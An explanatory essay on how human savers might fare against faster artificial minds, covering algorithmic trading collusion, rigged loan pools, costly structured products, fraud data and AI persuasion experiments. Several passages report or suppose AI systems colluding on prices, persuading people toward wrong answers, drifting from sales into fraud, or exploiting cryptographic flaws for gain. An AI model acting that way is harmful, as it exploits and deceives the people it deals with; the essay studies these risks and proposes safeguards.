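A simple case shows why faster minds might want to move prices against human savers. Two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they order raise the price by $1.

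| Orders | Price rises by | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both order 4,000 shares | $8 | $16,000 each |
| Both order 3,000 shares | $6 | $18,000 each |
| One orders 4,000, the other 3,000 | $7 | $20,000 and $15,000 |

They do better if both hold back, but each can gain by ordering more while the other holds back. Competition therefore leads them to order 4,000 each. To keep holding back, they need a way to punish cheating, and human cartels usually have to communicate to do that.

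Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether algorithms could collude without communicating. In each round of their simulation, two algorithms saw the true value of an asset and chose how much to trade. The other participants were a market maker, "noise traders" who trade for reasons such as needing cash, and investors who buy when the price looks low and sell when it looks high, without following the news. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score for each possible action in each situation. They tried actions at random at first and gradually settled on those with the highest scores. They could see the previous price but not each other's orders.

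In markets with little noise, the algorithms learned to hold back their trading and to punish one that traded harder. When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade harder for a single round, it made extra money, but in the next round both traded hard and both were worse off. When the researchers removed the previous price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profits from holding back disappeared.

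In noisy markets the algorithms also held back, but by mistake. When a large order lost a lot of money through bad luck, its score fell and the algorithm stopped trying it. When good luck gave an order too high a score, the algorithm repeated it until the score came down. Luck affects the results of large orders more, so both algorithms ended up avoiding them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

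In the low-noise market, the algorithms earned about 10 percent more than competing traders would, which put their profits three-quarters of the way from competitive levels to those of a perfect cartel. Each made about 54 units a round, and the combined 108 came from investors who ignored the news. Competing traders would have taken about 98 of that anyway through ordinary adverse selection. In a market with few such investors, the noise traders bore the whole loss. The bookkeeper is a noise trader, since she sells because she needs cash. If collusion raised her costs in the same proportion, the $200 a year she lost to informed traders in the earlier example would become $220.

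### Objections to the simulations

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", arguing that a secret agreement requires an agreement. The distinction matters to a prosecutor, but a saver pays the same price whether or not there was an agreement.

A more practical difficulty is that the algorithms learned slowly, needing between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. But firms can run those rounds in a simulated market before they trade with real money, and *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that newer methods reach high prices after much shorter training, at least when the algorithms set prices for goods. A stronger objection is that most of the simulations had only two informed traders, and the extra profits shrank as Dou and colleagues raised the number toward nine.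 In a real market, high profits would also attract new traders who had not learned to hold back. Dou and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, questioned whether Q-learning traders that collude punish cheating. They copied a running simulated market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat by trading harder, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets. In their main trading market, the rival never reacted and cheating was profitable. With very little noise, the rival did react, but so weakly that cheating was still profitable. The traders stopped holding back once the algorithm also updated its scores for orders it had not placed. A mind that considers what it would have earned by trading more would also see that holding back was a mistake, so this sort of collusion should become rarer as traders get smarter.

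Deliberate collusion could become easier, though, and experiments with language models offer some evidence on whether it has begun. Tran and Yu put models, including GPT-5.5, in the same kind of trading market and told them only to maximize profit. The models earned no more than competing traders would, and none punished a rival unless instructed to. In a separate game where the models set prices for goods, GPT-5.2 responded to a rival's price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

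Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against copies of itself. In one market it earned 15 percent more than competing traders would, about as much as a cartel would. But it had only learned to order a quantity equal to the asset's value, and it did the same when no rival was present.

Instructions can change this behavior. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five language models bought and five sold over thirty rounds. They colluded sooner and more strongly when pressured to make more profit. The study used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind today's best. Tran and Yu did not test the strongest models from other companies or let their traders use outside tools, so their results don't show that capable agents would compete.

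Copying is another reason for caution. Markets can give good prices even when individual traders are foolish, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running the same model may all make the same mistake. They might also find it easier to cooperate, since each could predict the others by considering what it would do. Most of Hanson's ems are copies of very few people, so an em market with millions of traders could contain far fewer independent minds than traders.

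### Who can wait

The bookkeeper can ignore a false price on any day she doesn't need to trade. Her slowness helps her, because manipulators running at 1,000 times human speed would experience one month of her life as 82 years. They would have to keep the price wrong for all that time, while equally fast rivals could profit by correcting it. If she keeps a year's spending in cash, she can skip a dozen monthly sales.

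Waiting for a false price to correct won't protect savers if the low price damages the company. Lenders and suppliers may treat a falling share price as bad news and withdraw, which makes the company worth less. A short seller can then buy back the shares at the lower price, and even owners who held on lose money.

A saver without a cash reserve must sell every month at whatever price she finds, but random errors in the price would cost her very little. If the price were 2 percent too low in half the months and 2 percent too high in the others, she would have to sell only 0.04 percent more shares over the year to raise the same amount of cash as at correct prices. But if the price were always 2 percent too low on the day she sold, she would lose $400 a year, or 0.1 percent of her savings. She could avoid much of that loss by varying the day.

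Borrowing is far more dangerous. Suppose she held $400,000 in shares and owed $200,000 against them, and the lender could sell all the shares if their value fell to $320,000. If a false price put them 20 percent too low for one afternoon, the lender could sell, and she would have $120,000 left after repaying the loan. Without the forced sale, she would have had $200,000 again by evening, net of the loan. Someone who knew these limits could push prices down to them and buy the shares that lenders sold.

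She would be just as stuck if she owned a contract that paid out according to a benchmark, a published figure such as the closing level of a share index. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021), from the consultancy Brattle, explains how a trader with a small market share can accept losses on trades that move the benchmark and recover them through larger positions tied to it. If a manipulator lost $20,000 on trades that pushed the figure down by 1 percent, it would make $50,000 on $5 million of contracts that gained from the fall. A saver with $100,000 on the other side would lose $1,000, and she wouldn't get it back when the figure recovered the next morning because her contract would already have settled.

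## Can a human judge a financial product designed by a cleverer mind?

The bookkeeper can buy a share in a large company without understanding the company, because rival traders have already competed over its price. A product that one firm designs and sells directly to savers usually has no price set by that kind of competition. The buyer has to work out its value from a contract in which the designer chose every term.

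Some contracts are easy to write but practically impossible for anyone else to value. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 by hand to get 39,888,977. Working back from 39,888,977 to the two factors takes much longer, and if the number had a thousand digits, no ordinary computer could finish. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a contract that contains such a number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of its factors. The seller knows the factors and can estimate what the contract is worth, but the buyer can't.

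Nobody sells contracts like that one. But Arora and colleagues show that a seller could hide a similar secret in a much more common product, a pool of loans.

### How a seller hides bad loans

Suppose a bank holds 100 mortgages, and each has a 90 percent chance of repaying $1 million and otherwise repays nothing. The bank could pool them, sell an investor the right to the first $80 million that comes in, and keep the rest. If the borrowers default independently, the chance that more than 20 default is less than one in a thousand, so the investor's share is much safer than any single mortgage. Bankers call this product a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The bank takes the first losses, which should reassure the investor that the bank isn't just getting rid of bad loans.

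This is less reassuring when the bank sells many pools at once, because it decides which loans go into which pool. Suppose there are eight towns, A to H, with four loans in each. A good loan repays $100 and a bad one repays nothing. The bank makes eight products, each from four loans in four different towns. The buyer gets $200 from a product if no more than two of its loans are bad, and nothing otherwise. The bank keeps whatever is left. It knows that every loan in B, E and G is bad and that all the others are good.

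| Product | Towns in a fair mix | Towns in a rigged mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C E | A C D H |
| 2 | B C D F | B C E G |
| 3 | C D E G | A B E G |
| 4 | D E F H | C D F H |
| 5 | A E F G | B D E G |
| 6 | B F G H | A D F H |
| 7 | A C G H | A C F H |
| 8 | A B D H | B E F G |

In the fair mix, no product has more than two bad loans, so all eight pay and the buyer receives $1,600. In the rigged mix, products 2, 3, 5 and 8 have three bad loans each and pay nothing, so she receives $800. The loans bring in $2,000 either way, and the seller keeps the rest.

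The buyer can see which towns are in each product, but she doesn't know which towns are bad. She could still catch the seller by looking for towns that appear together too often. In the fair mix, no three towns share more than one product, while B, E and G share four in the rigged one. With eight towns, she has only 56 groups of three to check. CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from a technology policy center at Princeton, uses an example with 1,000 products and 1,000 classes of loan in place of towns. If 100 classes were bad, the number of groups she would have to check would have 140 digits.

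Computer scientists picture this as a network, with a dot for each product and each class of loan, and a line wherever a product includes a loan from that class. The rigged mix contains a cluster with unusually many lines, called a planted dense subgraph. Some ways of looking for one are quicker than checking every group, such as counting how many classes each pair of products shares. Arora and colleagues examined the best methods they knew and found that a seller with a large portfolio could make the cluster too faint for any of them to detect and still profit.

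A faint cluster can do a lot of damage because a small change is enough to push a product over its limit. Suppose a product contains 10,000 loans, each with an even chance of failing, and pays out unless more than 5,150 of them fail. About 5,000 will fail, and the number will rarely be more than 150 away from that, so the product will almost always pay. But if the seller replaces 600 of the loans, or 6 percent, with ones certain to fail, the expected number of failures rises to 5,300 and the product will almost never pay.

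### What the buyer loses

Arora and colleagues compare the buyer's loss with what the bad loans would have cost her if she had bought all the loans directly. Their formulas leave out constant factors, so they show only the rough scale of the loss. The table applies them to 10,000 classes of loan packed into 2,500 products of 400 loans each. It shows the loss for every $100 the bad loans would have cost her directly.

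| Type of product | Fair mix | Rigged mix |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in full or not at all | $20 | $200 |
| Pays less as more loans fail | $1 | $10 |

Pooling loans protects the buyer when the mix is fair, as economists had long argued, but when the mix is rigged, the all-or-nothing product costs her twice as much as the bad loans themselves. The more common type, which is not all-or-nothing, is much less dangerous. The worst case is a "CDO-squared", a product made from other CDOs. Under suitable conditions, an all-or-nothing CDO-squared is almost sure to pay if it is fair and almost sure to pay nothing if it is rigged.

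A buyer who knew about these tricks would offer less or refuse to buy. That would hurt honest sellers, who have no easy way to prove their products are free of them. In one of the paper's examples, the seller needs cash and values a dollar's worth of loans at only 90 cents. It loses about 2.3 percent of the portfolio's full value if buyers can check for clusters, about 8.5 percent if they can't, and 9 percent if it sells nothing.

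It would be hard to find out whether anyone has done this, because the trades are mostly private. Even after losing money, a buyer might be unable to prove that the seller cheated. In a shorter version of the paper (2011), the same researchers describe a case that didn't depend on a hidden pattern. American regulators alleged that Goldman Sachs and an investor who was betting against mortgages had worked together to choose particularly bad ones for a product called Abacus. Two European banks, both professional investors, bought parts of it without knowing how Goldman had selected the mortgages, and lost almost $1 billion within months.

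### Why thinking faster doesn't help the buyer

The hidden-loan result depends on an unproven conjecture that no efficient method can tell a rigged portfolio from a fair one. This conjecture is stronger than the better-known one that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. P versus NP was still unresolved in late November 2026. If P equals NP, buyers could in principle find the clusters efficiently. A proof that they differ would show only that some cases are hard, but the seller needs typical cases to be hard.

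*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest $k$-Subgraph* (2023) gives the conjecture some indirect support by establishing limits on what one powerful family of algorithms can do with this kind of problem. Someone could still discover a better method, and a faster mind that found one might keep it secret.

If the conjecture is true, it limits faster minds too. Suppose a buyer had to test every possible combination of loan classes, and each added class doubled the work. A buyer that thought 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more classes in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. The seller can plant the cluster in moments. So whoever designs the product and knows which loans are bad has the advantage, and a slow human could in principle use it against a faster mind. But the bookkeeper would rarely be in that position if faster minds made most of the loans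 and designed most of the products.

Computing power matters more with other products. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* (Braverman and Pasricha, 2014) studies options on options, such as the right to buy a right to buy a share. Accurately pricing one with three layers could take about a billion billion steps. A computer that did a trillion steps a second would need 12 days, and one 1,000 times faster would need 17 minutes. The trader with the faster computer could buy or sell before the other trader knew what the option was worth.

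A reader of the CITP post objected that real portfolios might be small enough to search, and that a buyer might need only an approximate price. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, conceded that they had not studied the products banks actually sell, but he expected those would be harder to analyze than their simple model. Settling for an approximate price wouldn't make the problem much easier if the conjecture is true, because even a rough estimate would let a buyer tell a badly rigged portfolio from a fair one. Barak also pointed out that investors mostly relied on simple simulations, which would miss a planted cluster.

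### Contracts a buyer can check

It may be impossible to show that a seller's own mix has no hidden cluster, but mathematicians can construct mixes that provably have none. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposed requiring sellers to use one of these. The buyer would then only have to check that the seller had followed the published pattern, which is easy.

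Suppose the seller in the example had to use the fair mix's pattern but could decide which town each letter stood for. No three letters share more than one product, so three bad towns could ruin at most one product. The buyer would receive at least $1,400, compared with $800 when the seller also chose the pattern.

Zuckerman's method limits only what a seller can gain by choosing which products the bad loans go into, so the buyer still loses if the whole portfolio is bad. The proof also requires each loan or class of loan to go into fairly few products, and it doesn't cover products made from other products, which are the most dangerous kind.

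Another proposal is to let public random numbers decide the mix. Arora and colleagues warn that real portfolios often have to meet other requirements, so a cluster could still arise without anyone planning it. Whoever found it first could exploit it, and a faster mind would usually find it before a human did.

The buyer could also demand a simpler contract. If she owned a tenth of every loan in the eight towns, with no limits or conditions, she would receive $200 no matter how the seller arranged the loans. She would give up the extra safety of being paid first, but the seller couldn't gain by moving the bad loans around.

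### What human buyers pay for complexity

Human savers already lose money to sellers of complicated products, even without a hidden cluster. Since the late 1990s, European banks have sold households more than €2 trillion of structured products, which pay according to a formula, usually one based on share prices. Jayanne 4, a French product from 2007, took in more than €2 billion and followed four share indexes for eight years. It credited savers with 5 percent for each of the first three years, then 5 percent for each later year in which the worst of the four indexes was no lower than at the start. At the end, savers got their money back plus either the total of these credits or the average of the group's gains measured every six months, up to a limit of 100 percent, whichever was larger. They received 116 percent of what they had put in, a return of about 1.8 percent a year.

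Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, studied 53,541 structured products sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. They measured complexity mainly by counting the features in each product's payout formula, such as a cap on gains or a payment that depends on an average price. For 141 of the products, they also estimated the bank's hidden markup, which is the price savers paid minus what it would cost a bank to buy the same payouts on the market.

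The hidden markup averaged 0.76 percent a year, and disclosed fees raised the total to 1.4 percent. Each additional feature was associated with about 0.34 percentage points more hidden markup a year and, among 5,282 products that had already paid out, about 0.4 points less return a year. Savings banks, whose customers mostly have low or middle incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did. Simpler products made up a shrinking share of the market, so customers who wanted one had less choice.

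If the bookkeeper put all $400,000 into products like these, 1.4 percent would cost her $5,600 a year. In the earlier example, she lost only $200 a year to better-informed traders.

*The dark side of financial innovation* (2011) found an even larger markup in the United States. Henderson and Pearson valued 64 issues of a popular product linked to individual shares, and estimated that buyers had paid almost 8 percent more than the products were worth. On reasonable assumptions about the shares, the average expected return was slightly below zero, so buyers could have expected to do better by holding cash.

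Both studies priced small samples, their estimates depend on the pricing models they used, and neither shows that complexity caused the high markups. *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), the published version of Celerier and Vallee's study, suggests that complexity is a by-product of selling to people who want high returns. Among products that paid a fixed coupon, the best-case return averaged 8.2 percent a year, more than twice the prevailing interest rate. Banks could advertise such high returns because the formulas contained conditions that often prevented savers from getting them.

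The economist Bruce Carlin offered another explanation in a 2009 model, in which sellers make prices hard to compare so that fewer customers can find the cheapest. Sellers that charge high prices profit from this confusion. Suppose ten sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $50 to provide. Of 1,000 customers, some find the lowest price and the rest, who are confused, choose a seller at random. A seller that charges $100 gets only a tenth of the confused customers. If 200 customers are confused, it makes 20 sales and a profit of $1,000, compared with 80 sales and a profit of $4,000 if 800 are confused.

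It is unclear whether more competition among faster minds would give savers simpler products. In Carlin's model, adding sellers can increase complexity, because each seller is less likely to be the cheapest and depends more on confused customers. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan and colleagues, 2023) reaches the opposite result with a model in which a buyer accepts or rejects the product a designer offers. In that model, less competition among designers leads to products that are both more complex and worse.

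### Can she keep refusing?

The bookkeeper can refuse any of these products she doesn't understand. This protects her however clever the designer is, because she doesn't need to find the trap. She will miss some good products, though. In the model of Asriyan and colleagues, designers offer more complex but also better products when their interests are closer to the buyer's. Still, a saver who can't tell the good ones from the bad has little reason to pay 1.4 percent a year for the chance of getting a good one.

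Complexity is harder to refuse when it is inside something that looks simple. The 2011 version of the hidden-loan paper mentions that an investment bank's ordinary shares could be among the most complex securities, since the bank may own products such as CDO-squareds. If faster minds ran most companies, the bookkeeper might not understand any of the businesses she part-owned. She couldn't protect herself just by choosing companies with simple reports. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) notes that managers sometimes write complicated reports to hide bad news and sometimes because they have more to explain.

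With shares, the bookkeeper can at least rely on the market price if enough rival traders understand the company. Insurance and pensions have no such price, and they are harder to avoid. A faster mind could write a health policy with exclusions that she would never think to ask about. She could hire a clever adviser to read it, if she could find one she trusted, or look at how the insurer had treated other customers. The insurer's record is more useful for judging a health policy than an annuity, which pays an income for life. A health policy usually lasts a year, and the insurer accepts or refuses many claims in that time, so customers can compare their experiences and leave. She might buy an annuity only once, and she could be too old to start again by the time she found out it was a bad one. Célérier and Vallée suggest that a similar delay may explain why sellers of structured products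 worried so little about their reputations, since savers often had to wait years to learn how a product had done.

She could choose short, standard policies that many other people hold, as long as insurers still offered them. Regulators could also ban some products, as Norway did in 2008 when it stopped banks from selling structured products to ordinary savers. But if every health policy became too complicated to understand, refusing them all would leave her uninsured. A $100,000 hospital bill would then cost her as much as paying 1.4 percent on her savings for 18 years.

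## Could humans be tricked or talked out of their savings?

The bookkeeper can refuse a contract she doesn't understand, but only if she knows someone is asking her to agree to one and can resist that person. Suppose $50,000 leaves her account. She may have sent it herself because a caller told her about a company that didn't exist, which is fraud. Someone may have obtained her password and moved the money without asking, which is theft of access. Or a salesman may have persuaded her, without lying, to pay $50,000 for something worth $20,000.

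Fraud and the theft of access to savings are crimes, so an investor could lose money to them only where the law fails to stop the criminal or recover the money. That often happens today, especially when the criminal is abroad. But the courts would enforce a sale that an investor was lawfully talked into.

### What fraud costs today

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from just over $12 billion the year before. About half of the money went to investment scams. These figures come from *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency.

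The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a higher total of $20.9 billion for losses from internet crime, including losses by businesses. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added. The FBI also breaks its figures down by age.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
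| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Losses reported by people over 60 rose 59 percent in a year, but the table doesn't show that older people are easier to fool. Novak (2026) notes in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about 51 percent of the nation's wealth, so a criminal who fooled every age group equally often would still take the most from them.

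The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. People over 60 reported about $3 billion in losses to the FTC for 2025, but the agency thinks the true figure was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

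American households own roughly $170 trillion, so people over 60 probably own at least $85 trillion. On these figures, fraud takes between 0.02 and 0.14 percent of their wealth each year. For someone with the bookkeeper's $400,000, that would average about $60 to $560 a year. Even the higher amount is only a tenth of what she would pay in fees and markups on the European structured products.

Fraud losses are uneven, which the average doesn't show. Of the older victims who reported to the FTC, 6 percent had lost $100,000 or more, and they accounted for 70 percent of the money lost. A yearly loss of 0.14 percent could mean that every saver loses a little, or that one in 700 loses everything. Fraud is closer to the second pattern, so the bookkeeper needs protection from one very large loss more than from small, repeated losses.

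### What AI has changed so far

In its first figures on AI-related complaints, which cover 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses. People over 60 lost $352 million of that. AI's true share of losses is probably higher, since the FBI thinks many victims don't realize how much AI was involved.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is mostly because AI-related complaints are more often about investments, where losses are large anyway. Among investment complaints, the average loss was about $145,000 with AI and $118,000 overall. AI may have made these scams somewhat more costly to their victims, but the figures can't prove this, because the people who noticed AI may differ from those who didn't.

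AI's larger effect could be to let criminals reach more people. Fake cryptocurrency investments cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of internet crime. Criminal organizations in Southeast Asia run many of these scams, and the FBI reports that they use trafficked people as forced labor. Gaining a victim's trust can take a long time, so the number of workers limits the number of victims. The FBI says AI already lets scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that appear different from one another. Cheap copies of fast minds would remove most of the remaining limit, making it worthwhile to target even people with only $5,000.

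Losses from account takeover are currently much smaller than those from investment fraud: the FBI received about 4,700 takeover complaints, with losses of $360 million, compared with $8.6 billion for investment fraud. Its warning about takeovers describes criminals who pretend to be a bank's support staff, so even these thefts often begin with deceiving the account holder. Criminals currently find it easier to persuade owners to send money than to break into their accounts. That could change if faster minds became much better at finding flaws in banking software, and the bookkeeper's good judgment would not help against such break-ins.

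### People who don't notice their own decline

No one has yet had to manage savings among minds a thousand times faster than their own. The closest parallel is aging, because an older person's ability to manage money can fall behind what her finances require.

*Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?* (Mazzonna and Peracchi, 2024) followed 16,270 Americans aged 50 to 80 who answered questions about their household's money in a national survey. The survey interviewed people every two years, and the data covered 1998 to 2014. At each interview, people first said whether their memory had become better or worse since the last one. An interviewer then read out ten words and asked them to recall as many as they could, once immediately and again a few minutes later. The two results together gave a score from 0 to 20.

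The researchers defined a severe memory loss as a drop of at least 20 percent between interviews. The average severe loss was almost four words, from a starting score of 11.7. Such a loss is far milder than dementia, and about 60 percent of the people in the study had at least one. In 77 percent of cases, the person said their memory was about the same or better. Mazzonna and Peracchi call these people "unaware".

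They then compared changes in wealth over the same two years, adjusting for age, education, earlier wealth and other differences. The table shows, in 2014 dollars, how each group's wealth changed relative to that of similar people with no severe memory loss.

| Group | Unaware of the decline | Aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, total wealth | −$31,100 | −$5,400 |
| Wealthiest quarter, total wealth | −$52,000 | +$40,900 |
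| Active in the stock market, financial wealth only | −$57,600 | +$22,700 |
| Owned no stocks, financial wealth only | −$11,000 | −$3,000 |

None of the results for aware people is statistically distinguishable from zero, so their apparent gains may be chance. Across the whole sample, unaware people lost about $25,700 more over two years than aware people, or 6.8 percent of average wealth. At that rate, the bookkeeper would lose about $13,600 a year, far more than today's average loss to fraud.

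The losses were largest in dollars among people who had recently bought or sold stocks, which fits the earlier evidence that trading on misplaced confidence is expensive. But people who owned no stocks were not clearly safer. They had only $53,500 in financial wealth on average, so a loss of $11,000 was about 21 percent of it, compared with 17 percent for the recent traders.

Having someone else manage the money may have helped. The researchers found no clear financial loss from being unaware of memory decline when the person affected did not handle the household's finances. People who were unaware had also tended to have better health and better memory scores before their decline, so their confidence had once been justified.

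Mazzonna and Peracchi tested several other explanations. People unaware of their memory loss didn't spend noticeably more, give more to their children or face higher medical bills. Falls in wealth caused by the stock market didn't make later memory loss more likely. But the study was observational, and people reported their own wealth. The survey recorded what people owned but not how they had lost it, so the researchers couldn't separate bad investments from fraud. They think bad investments probably caused more of the losses.

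Like the unaware group, the bookkeeper could fall behind without feeling any different. She has decades of experience judging whether strangers sound honest, and her judgment would feel just as reliable after it had stopped working. She might therefore go on making decisions she should have stopped making.

But she would have some advantages over them. Her mind would not be declining, so she could still remember a rule and follow it. She would also almost certainly notice that faster minds ran the economy, though she might not notice how skillfully one of them was manipulating her in a particular conversation. Awareness seems to have protected people in the study, but it is not clear how, since those who knew about their decline didn't move their money out of risky assets any more than the others did.

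In other ways her position would be worse. An older person today can ask a daughter or a friend whose judgment is still as good as a salesman's, but every human the bookkeeper could ask would be as far behind as she was. A thousandfold difference in speed is also a much greater disadvantage than losing a few words on a memory test. Many of the losses in the study probably came from the owners' own mistakes, without anyone trying to cause them. The 6.8 percent therefore measures what overconfidence costs in today's markets, and a capable opponent could take more.

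### How persuasive is AI?

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a quiz experiment with 1,242 people. Those taking the quiz earned money for answering correctly, while a partner in a text chat tried to steer them toward a correct or incorrect answer. The partner was either a person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers followed the model about 8 percentage points more often than the humans did. The model was more persuasive whether it was steering them toward correct answers or incorrect ones.

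In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political views, the odds that the opponent moved toward its side were 81 percent higher than in a debate between two humans. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

Personal information mattered much less in a far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. How developers trained and instructed the models mattered more, and the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A firm that rewarded an AI salesman only for sales might therefore also get more false statements without asking for them, and lawful persuasion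 could turn into fraud.

These advantages over humans are real but modest, and nobody in the experiments was deciding whether to hand over their savings. People probably give up a quiz answer or a political opinion more easily than $50,000. But the models tested are well behind today's best, and each had only a short conversation with a stranger. A faster mind could spend what felt to it like years studying the bookkeeper.

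It could also keep trying. Suppose each sales conversation has a 1 percent chance of persuading her to accept a bad deal, and that the chances are independent. With one conversation a day, she would have a 97 percent chance of accepting at least one bad deal within a year. If the chance per conversation were 0.1 percent, the yearly chance would still be 31 percent. She might learn to recognize the attempts, which would make these estimates too high, or she might get tired, which would make them too low. Either way, having fewer conversations or limiting how much she can lose on any one deal would protect her more than being good at refusing.

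### Proving what she owns

Even a saver who never trades or answers the telephone has to know what she owns. The critic who worries about forged records says long-term investing has worked for ordinary people because capital tends to rise in value, savers have enough information to make sensible choices, and they can defend their ownership if someone interferes with it. He thinks powerful AI would leave the first two conditions mostly intact, since a saver mainly needs to know that she should spread her money widely and wait. But the third depends on her being able to find out whether someone has violated her claim.

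He imagines a person whose home network has been compromised. Her brokerage page shows her shares as worthless, and the news sites and videos she checks all show the same thing, because an AI is generating everything she sees. Colleagues give her conflicting accounts, and she can't be sure that the police officer on the phone is real. He regards this as a crude version of the danger. He thinks it more likely that clever legal moves would take a shareholder's money and that she would never get the information she needed to challenge them.

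He replies that for most of history it was as easy to write a lie as the truth, and people relied on institutions with a reputation to protect. Even if every digital record became easy to forge, a trusted news organization could survive, if necessary by carving its headlines in stone and delivering them to readers. But a forger could set up an identical shop next door with slightly different stones. He concludes that reliable institutions are possible but not guaranteed, and that savers shouldn't depend on shares in the very long run.

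The imagined attack has a weakness that he doesn't discuss. A false screen doesn't transfer any shares, so the attacker gains only if the bookkeeper acts on what she sees, for example by selling cheaply or paying someone to recover her money. The attacker also has to control every source she might use, because a single honest one, such as a visit to the broker's office or a neighbor who holds the same fund, is enough to show her the truth. One inspection a year, at an unpredictable time, would be enough to expose a long-running deception.

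This works only if the institution's own records and assets are safe. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and American investigators blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on the exchange's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element in the theft, and that the other steps needed no AI.

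The theft is a problem for the reply about trusted institutions. Even if a customer has an accurate record of what an exchange owes her, she can recover only what the exchange has left. An institution that holds many people's savings is also worth months of an attacker's effort, which no single saver would be, and the AI tools it uses to keep up with faster attackers are another target. Still, the hackers mostly exploited human trust, so the theft is weak evidence about whether a well-defended institution could hold out against much faster minds.

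Electronic ownership also depends on cryptography. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can practically produce but that anyone can check. Someone who found a way to forge signatures could send instructions that looked exactly like the bookkeeper's. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described weaknesses in cryptography that they had found and reported to the American government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and they had restricted access to the findings.

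So far, the discoverers have warned others and kept the details private. A faster mind that found such a weakness could use it instead, and its victims might not learn that the method existed until their money was gone. Savers' exposure would depend on how their ownership was recorded. On a public blockchain, anyone with a valid signature can usually move the tokens, and nobody has the authority to reverse the transfer. The people who keep a company's share register can compare it with older copies, and a court can order them to correct it. The bookkeeper's shares would be safer on such a register than as tokens that anyone with the key could move, as long as someone noticed the forgery and the old copies survived.

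### Limits she can set in advance

She can't win an argument with a mind that has had five years to prepare, but she can limit how much money she would lose if it persuaded her. The simplest way is a limit on withdrawals. She sells about $1,670 of shares a month to live on. Suppose her broker will release no more than $2,000 a month, whatever she signs, and will raise the limit only after 90 days' notice. A criminal who deceived her and was discovered after six months could take at most $12,000, or 3 percent of her savings. If she gave notice on the first day, however, the limit would protect her for only three months, so the notice would have to prompt someone else to ask questions during that time.

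A delay is most useful against invented emergencies. Inland News Today describes criminals who pose as a bank or a government agency and warn the victim that her money is about to be stolen, so that she will quickly move it somewhere "safe". If every large transfer took 30 days, the supposed emergency would pass and she would have time to visit her bank. A criminal who thought faster couldn't get the money released any sooner. Delays are weaker against a scam that builds trust over months. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, reports that investment scams took $1.06 billion from people over 60, often after contact on social media. A victim who believes she has found a good investment may be willing to wait.

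She could also require a second person's signature. If a persuader had an independent 10 percent chance of convincing each of two people, it would convince both only 1 percent of the time. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because the persuader could work on both people at once. If the bookkeeper's sister signed whatever the bookkeeper recommended, the second signature would add nothing. Her sister would protect her better by never discussing the merits of an offer and refusing any payment above $5,000 to a new recipient.

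An investor's strongest protection is to hold something she cannot sign away. Under American law, a retiree already can't sell or pledge her future payments from Social Security, the state pension. She can still be tricked out of this month's money after it arrives, but next month's will come anyway. A trust can protect private savings in a similar way by paying her an income but not letting her sell the assets or promise the income to anyone else. She would then depend on whoever ran the trust, who might be disloyal.

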